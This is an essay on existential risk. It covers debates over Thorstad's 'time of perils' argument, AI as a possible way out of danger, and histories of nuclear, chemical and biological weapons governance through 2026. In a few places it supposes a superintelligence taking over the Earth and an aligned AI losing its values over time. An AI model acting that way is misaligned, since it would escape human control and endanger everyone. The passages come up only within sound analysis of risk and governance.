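But his claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk does not hold if the time of perils is short. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that the main term of the formula rises with *r* as long as *N* is less than 1/*r*. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, a higher risk therefore makes reducing it more valuable if the danger lasts less than six centuries.

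### Doubts about the reasons for a fall

Cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Thorstad thinks none of the reasons he examines supports a fall this large within a few centuries.

Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. A reader replied that technology probably has an upper limit and that there may be few dangerous inventions left to find. That is possible, but the time of perils would be short only if the limit were close, and nobody knows where it is.

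Thorstad doubts that greater political unity and patience would make enough difference. If a country with 5% of the world's people cares only about its own population, a world government would have twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, which he considers far too small an increase. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. But the twentyfold figure measures the reason to act, and the risk need not fall by the same factor. Some dangers might disappear after a modest effort, and others might persist despite any amount of effort. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't rule out better institutions as a route to safety, though they remain unproven.

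He also doubts the economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety, partly because it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the danger comes from new technology.

Settling space would protect people well against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, and he thinks someone able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around other stars would have years of warning, but he doesn't expect any to exist for millennia.

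Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if widely distributed. Another critic argued on the EA Forum that settlements on Mars would have airlocks and tightly controlled air, and would probably see people dying on Earth before a pathogen reached them. If the number of settlements doubled every century, there would be over a million after twenty centuries. Thorstad thought this too fast, since the nearest star system is more than four light years away. He also imagined a virus that lay dormant until it had infected everyone, including the colonists. Another reader worried that sending weapons across such distances would be easier than building trust across them. Settling space seems to protect well against accidents and natural disasters, but poorly against an enemy hunting for every settlement.

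### AI as the way out

*High risk, low reward* leaves out AI as too large a subject for the paper. This is a serious omission, because AI is the largest source of risk in Ord's estimates, and most people who believe in a time of perils also see AI as the way to end it.

AI might bring its own time of perils. If the first superintelligence does not destroy humanity, any later dangerous system would face an opponent with a head start. Much of the danger would then be a step risk, faced only once, and it would be a mistake to count it again in every future century. But the first superintelligence might not keep its good values for millions of years.

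Writing for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard breaks the case for AI as the way out of existential danger into 18 premises, ranging from the claim that advanced AI is possible to the moral view that future lives count almost as much as present ones. He thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability, perhaps under 1%, but he does not assign probabilities to the individual premises and allows that some may be unnecessary.

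Most of the 18 premises concern whether the danger is high now or whether the future would be good. Only five are about AI lowering the risk and keeping it low. Aligned AI must be able to solve the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI and stay aligned indefinitely. It must also never fall under a bad actor's control or be defeated by an unforeseen danger. If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. The premises are not independent, because an AI that could do one of these things would probably be better at the others. It is therefore a good deal more likely that the risk falls than that the whole argument Rethink Priorities examines is true.

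Bernard also asks what freedoms people would have to give up for such protection. Shulman's AI police could keep the world safe for a very long time, but the same stability could keep a bad government in power.

### Is a constant risk realistic?

Several critics reject Thorstad's starting point. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) considers the extinction risk of 0.1% a year used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. If that rate stayed constant, humanity's chance of surviving a century would be about 90%, which Rendall finds plausible, but its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than 1 in 22,000. He thinks the second figure is much too low, since some dangers are step risks and others may turn out not to exist. If superintelligence is impossible, for example, it poses no risk in any century, so the chance that it is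 possible shouldn't be counted again for each one.

Uncertainty about the rate also makes long survival more likely than an average rate would suggest. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% every century and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, the average is about 10%. At that rate, the chance of surviving 20 centuries would be 12%. The true chance is about 50%, because humanity would almost certainly survive in the safer case. Anyone alive after 20 centuries could be nearly 99% sure of living in the safer world. Their estimate of the risk for the next century would be about 0.3%, down from about 10% at the start, even though nobody had made anything safer.

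This objection improves the outlook for humanity, but it does not refute Thorstad's result. If the risk rate is constant, removing this century's risk gains one century's worth whether the rate is 20% or 0.1%, so the average gain is the same. The gain can be larger only if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will be much lower later. Rendall thinks there is, and gives a 5% to 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival.

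### How likely does a time of perils have to be?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper that preceded *High risk, low reward*, called the hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that if a time of perils would make reducing risk enormously valuable, even a 1% chance of it can make the expected value high. In the most favourable case in the table, a 1% chance of gaining 1,600 centuries is an expected gain of 16 centuries, far more than the one century gained under a constant risk. But if the danger lasts 20 centuries, 1% of the gain is only about a third of a century.

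In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that nobody is entitled to the 1% without an argument. The version of the hypothesis that produces very large values combines four claims: risk is now about 10% to 20% a century, it will fall sharply within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Countless other detailed stories about the future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and would give it a probability below 10^(−100).

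Yetter-Chappell answers that the time of perils is far more credible than that, and that he used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. The comparison seems unfair, because most people want to survive and will try to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. In the forum discussion, one reader noted that natural risk has been low throughout human history, so the question is whether the recent rise will last. Others answered that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, and the first reader accepted that this made a single fall less likely than he had thought.

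The possibility of repeated danger is the hardest problem for the hypothesis. If one century in every hundred carried a 20% risk, humanity would last about 500 centuries on average, even if the centuries in between were perfectly safe. A few later dangers would matter much less if each were brief and smaller than the last, because their total risk could still be small.

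## How far has the world succeeded in governing nuclear weapons?

People have tried to manage nuclear weapons for longer than any other technology that might be existentially dangerous. They began before anyone knew how to build a bomb. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, and far fewer countries have them than governments once expected. But the danger has lasted for eighty years, and several of the agreements that limited it have ended.

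### Secrecy before the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. He applied for a patent in 1934, and in 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history of the episode, that British physicists responded coolly. They disliked secrecy on principle, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction would never work. None of the reactions he was considering at the time would have worked.

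News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, to say he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. That week, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back Columbia's results. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled Paris to propose that physicists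 still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, but Joliot refused. His team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and a mistaken American news release had led them to think the main result was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would be enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their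 governments.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which meant a reactor could use ordinary graphite to slow them down. This time Fermi's superior at Columbia asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less sure, because Soviet physicists did publish an accurate figure for graphite and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Szilard also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to withhold a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was screening every American paper on fission, without a government order.

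The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to write a history of these efforts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions that Joliot's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes, and that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to join, so one refusal was enough to defeat it.

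Wartime secrecy worked no better against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the American and British work, including a detailed design of the plutonium bomb, and Ord cites estimates that this saved Soviet scientists one to two years. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply for long. Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it. In September 1944, two senior American science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity, the first American test.

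### The plans for international control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to prevent an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He put this to President Roosevelt in 1944, in a memorandum that called for international control but did not say how it would work. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, that Bohr misread the meeting and that Roosevelt came away with little except a suspicion that Bohr was a security risk. Telling the Soviets would have given away little, since their spies were already getting the secrets, but Roosevelt and Churchill could not have known that.

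The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, headed the consultants who drafted most of it. They proposed a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority, which would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries, and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would also do research, including on weapons. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, but the authority would license and inspect them and supply their fuel.

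Oppenheimer's group thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they wanted the dangerous plants to belong to the authority. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge what its operators intended. If only the authority could run such plants, discovering one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed that the authority spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have them all if the scheme collapsed. That would have reassured the weaker powers, but it would also have left several countries with a quick route to the bomb. A more serious weakness was the plan to "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would spoil it for weapons and that chemists could not remove. Within weeks, other scientists correctly objected that this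 was impractical. The report also left open whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch changed it in several ways, partly because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June 1946, in a speech quoted by Williams (2005) of the Carnegie Endowment, he told the delegates they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

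| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private companies run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants able to make bomb material | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them but promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages, once the authority exists | The same, but a survey of Soviet resources comes first | The United States destroys them within three months |
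| Violations | A warning to other countries, which then decide what to do | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could pull out and lose little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Inspection itself threatened the Soviet Union, a closed and weaker country, because anything that proved to Americans that it was keeping its promise could also show them what to bomb.

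Much of the public argument was about the veto, which hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan's chances. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

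Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history that Soviet leaders rejected the plan because they saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. The alliance was breaking down, each government distrusted the other, and the American debate over international control had become mixed up with a partisan fight over who should run the domestic atomic programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, but warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

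The Baruch Plan showed that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon could offer, as official policy, to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the offer to the shock of the bomb, the recent memory of a terrible war, and well-organised lobbying by scientists. The opportunity was brief. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947, over 100 in 1949 and over 10,000 by 1959. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its commission in 1952.

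### The partial regime that followed

Governments then stopped trying to control the whole technology and made separate agreements about parts of it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it owns no mines or enrichment plants. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency takes to be about 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspections work best at sites that a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared one. The agency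 has since offered an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. If inspectors find a violation, the agency can report it to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone.

Two agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive. The hotline of 1963 gave the two governments a direct link, so that either could explain an accident or a false alarm before the other reacted. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of the same year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They still allowed underground tests, because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development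 of weapons, because testing continued underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and many others later as it got cheaper. The two superpowers, though rivals, worked together to prevent this. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that tested before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament,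 with no deadline.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested one in 1974. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The NPT only partly explains this restraint, since American protection also gave several allies less reason to want their own weapons. But these cases show that countries able to make a dangerous technology do not always make it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb three years later.

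A further set of agreements limited the American and Soviet arsenals themselves.

| Treaty | Signed | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Restricted defences against missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
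| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not warheads. Both sides therefore put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. The campaign group ControlAI nevertheless argues in *Cold War to Code War* that SALT prepared the way for later cuts. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, which Soviet leaders had refused for forty years. That change came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so strict verification was at least as much a result of better relations as a cause of them.

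The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network, which would provide much of the verification for a complete ban, is already running and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

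### Where things stand in 2026

The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen 83% by the start of 2026, when SIPRI counted 12,187. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen to nine: the five that the NPT recognises plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). SIPRI's total is higher than these two arsenals combined partly because it includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

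New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in over half a century. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections to verify compliance had already stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Both sides said they were still keeping to the limits. Putin offered to do so for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer. The two governments agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had been suspended since 2021.

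American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense, because it leaves out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600, and Fox News reports a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese government refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Russia wants Britain and France included if China is.

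Limits among three rivals are also harder to design. Two countries can accept equal numbers. But suppose each of three countries fears that the other two might combine against it, and insists on matching both together. If their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, they need

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c* and *c* ≥ *a* + *b*.

Adding these gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), which is possible only if none of the three has any weapons. A three-way treaty therefore requires at least two of the countries to accept fewer weapons than their rivals have combined. That may be safe for a country whose submarines could survive an attack and strike back, but it is hard to defend in domestic politics.

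Negotiations had not begun by late September, when *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported the Russian government's complaint about the delay. In October its spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous", and Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An Ninh Thủ Đô. The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This statement does not itself limit any weapons. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev said the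 same in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

The informal halt to testing is also under strain. Trump called for new American tests in late 2025, although his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin said Russia would test if the United States did. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secret testing, which China denied. When New START expired, North Korea was still the only country to have openly set off a nuclear explosion since 1998.

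The NPT remains in force, but its members struggle to agree on how well it is working. Their 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without a joint final document.

### Has this been a success?

The world has governed nuclear weapons better than many people feared in 1946. No city has been destroyed in a nuclear war since then, most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to, and about thirty countries get electricity from nuclear power. This partial system of control has let people gain much of the benefit of a dual-use technology while limiting the weapons to a few countries.

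Nuclear governance has not produced existential security, which requires safeguards that last. Most of its safeguards have an expiry date or a clause that lets a country leave, and governments have used those clauses when relations worsened, which is when limits matter most. The fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,187 reduces the damage a war could do, but it does not reduce the chance of war in the same proportion. A crisis between two countries with 1,500 deployed warheads each could start in much the same way as one between countries with 10,000 each. The reduction is also reversible, because the knowledge, factories and much of the bomb material remain.

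The nuclear-armed states still depend on nuclear weapons for their security, and so do dozens of allies under their protection. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, argued in 2019 that arms control has inherent contradictions as a way of ending the nuclear threat. A treaty that limits warheads to 1,550 also treats having 1,550 as acceptable. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

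The regime also does poorly on fairness. Everyone on Earth would suffer from a large nuclear war, yet nine governments decide whether to keep the weapons. The NPT made this inequality tolerable to most countries by promising disarmament, and that promise is becoming harder to believe as arsenals grow again.

Nobody can say whether these agreements prevented human extinction. In 2022 Ord thought there was a live possibility that soot from burning cities would cool the planet, ruin harvests and cause human extinction, but his 2024 update found no established pathway to extinction from a war with current arsenals. Even if the agreements didn't prevent extinction, they may have prevented a catastrophe larger than any the world has seen, and perhaps a much larger arms race.

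### Deterrence, norms or luck

Scholars disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and the disagreement matters because each explanation gives different advice.

Many strategists think deterrence is the main reason no two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war with each other, although China and the Soviet Union clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response so damaging that attacking would make no sense. By the late 1960s, both superpowers could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war rarer. If deterrence has kept the peace, cutting arsenals too far or too unevenly could be dangerous.

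Deterrence does not easily explain why nuclear-armed states have not used their weapons against countries that could not retaliate in kind. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, attributes much of this restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong and would make a country an outcast. If she is right, threats and casual talk about nuclear use are dangerous in themselves, since they could weaken the taboo. Sceptics reply that leaders had practical reasons for restraint, such as a lack of suitable targets or the fear that a powerful ally of the enemy would respond. The strength of the taboo is also hard to judge until a leader faces a defeat that a nuclear weapon might prevent.

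Others put more weight on luck. Deterrence and norms can influence someone deciding whether to start a war, but they offer less protection against a false alarm or an officer who misunderstands an order. Such incidents have nearly caused disaster more than once. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since even a 1% chance of use each year would leave a 44% chance of getting this far without it. If luck has played a large part, the priority is to give leaders more time and better information, for example by taking missiles off high alert.

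The explanations are compatible, and each seems to fit different cases. Deterrence is the most convincing explanation for why the superpowers have not deliberately attacked each other, while the taboo better explains why nuclear weapons have not been used in wars against countries without them. Luck matters most in accidents and crises, where leaders who wanted to avoid war could still have stumbled into one. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 therefore does not show that deterrence can be relied on indefinitely. Even if deterrence prevents nearly every deliberate attack, it could still fail through a mistake, and over enough years one failure is likely.

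### What carries over to other technologies

Most attempts to draw wider lessons from this history are now about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to recommend policies for AI. Hatz concludes that the comparison is valuable even though the technologies are very different, because researchers mostly use it to learn what fails, to borrow concepts, and to show that radical proposals can be taken seriously, rather than to find institutions to copy.

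The review is better evidence of how researchers use the nuclear analogy than of how good their advice is. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so her sample favours researchers who already found it useful. None of the proposals for a new international AI body has a track record that could show whether the nuclear lesson was the right one.

The warnings are the most persuasive part, because they apply wherever the obstacle is similar, even if the technology is not. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept an agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. They think the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Ord's warning is about secrecy. He expects that even if a group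 working on powerful AI were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. Its lead would therefore leave little time for safety work it had postponed until the end.

The IAEA is a popular model for an international AI agency, but most studies that consider it stress its limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies, not governments, lead AI development, and no equivalent of Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the political scientists Horowitz and Kahn go further and argue that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

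Zaidi and Dafoe identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that could matter even more. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further gains in AI capability would similarly stop being useful. If there is no such point, each side would give up more by limiting AI than it did under New START, and the limit would be harder to keep.

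The concepts behind nuclear governance are easier to apply to AI than its institutions are. Some strategists have adapted deterrence to AI, and others have adapted controls on bomb material, with advanced computer chips in place of uranium. Hatz describes one such proposal by Sastry and colleagues, who admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied. She also cites Ding's work on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Simple devices were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and considerable trust because explaining them could reveal how a country's own weapons worked.

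The proposals of 1946 have also led some researchers to reconsider international ownership. In another study from the review, Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to emerging technologies. A government has proposed such a plan before, but rival powers have never accepted one.

How much of nuclear governance can be applied to another technology depends on what it takes to build that technology. A bomb requires rare material and large plants that are difficult to hide, so inspectors have had something to look for since 1957. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) therefore suggests a nuclear-style system only for AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic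 engineering may be a better model.

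## What do chemical weapons, biology and the ozone layer show?

Nuclear inspectors can look for rare material and large plants, but some dangerous technologies need neither. A factory can make nerve agents with much the same equipment it uses for pesticides, and a pathogen makes copies of itself. Governments and scientists have still tried to restrain several such technologies, with very uneven results.

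### Chemical weapons

Governments banned one form of gas warfare before anyone had used it on a large scale. At The Hague in 1899, the main European powers promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million.

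The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many joined on condition that they could use gas against anyone who used it first. In practice the protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first, and it worked best between enemies who could retaliate. Germany and the Allies held large stocks throughout the Second World War without using them against each other in battle, although Germany used gas to murder people on a vast scale in its extermination camps. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas in China. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds in a chemical attack on the town of Halabja.

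The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. Each member declares its stocks and weapons factories, then destroys them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists. The first covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and members may keep only small amounts for research. The other two cover chemicals that industry needs, so companies can make them but must declare large amounts and accept inspections. Members may not trade chemicals on the first two lists with countries outside the convention, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, though none has ever done so.

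Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and were supposed to destroy them all by 2007. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Old munitions leak and can explode, and people living near the American depots objected to burning nerve agents there, so engineers had to develop other methods. These problems, rather than cheating, caused most of the American delay.

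The ban has not ended the use of chemical weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government joined the convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns. No convention could abolish chlorine, because cities need it to clean their water. According to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks.

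Historians disagree about why most armies gave up gas. Bret Devereaux argued in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) that it is not much use to a modern army. Masks and suits protect trained soldiers, the wind can carry gas the wrong way, and high explosives usually do more damage for the same effort. On this view, the great powers banned a weapon they did not need, and the governments that still use it have weaker armies or unprotected victims. Richard Price had answered earlier versions of this argument in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that armies have often adopted weapons they first thought dishonourable or awkward, and that the peculiar stigma attached to gas kept them from doing the same with it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, leaves the question open, listing nuclear, biological and "maybe" chemical weapons among valuable technologies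 people have restrained, but adding that perhaps they just aren't useful.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The weapons' low military value made the ban easy to keep, but it does not explain why governments spent decades negotiating inspections and then paid billions to destroy their stockpiles.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and his advisers saw that germ weapons could give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, and Fakti.bg's *Новата опасност* puts its membership at 189 countries. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where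 any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was an original member of the convention and expanded its weapons programme almost as soon as it signed. From 1973 the government built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like an ordinary pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people in the wider programme worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

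Inspections might not have uncovered the programme much sooner. Tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a government can destroy an incriminating culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a tiny sample after they leave. From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a determined cheat but intrusive enough to expose the secrets of companies and of research on defences against disease. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and riskier.

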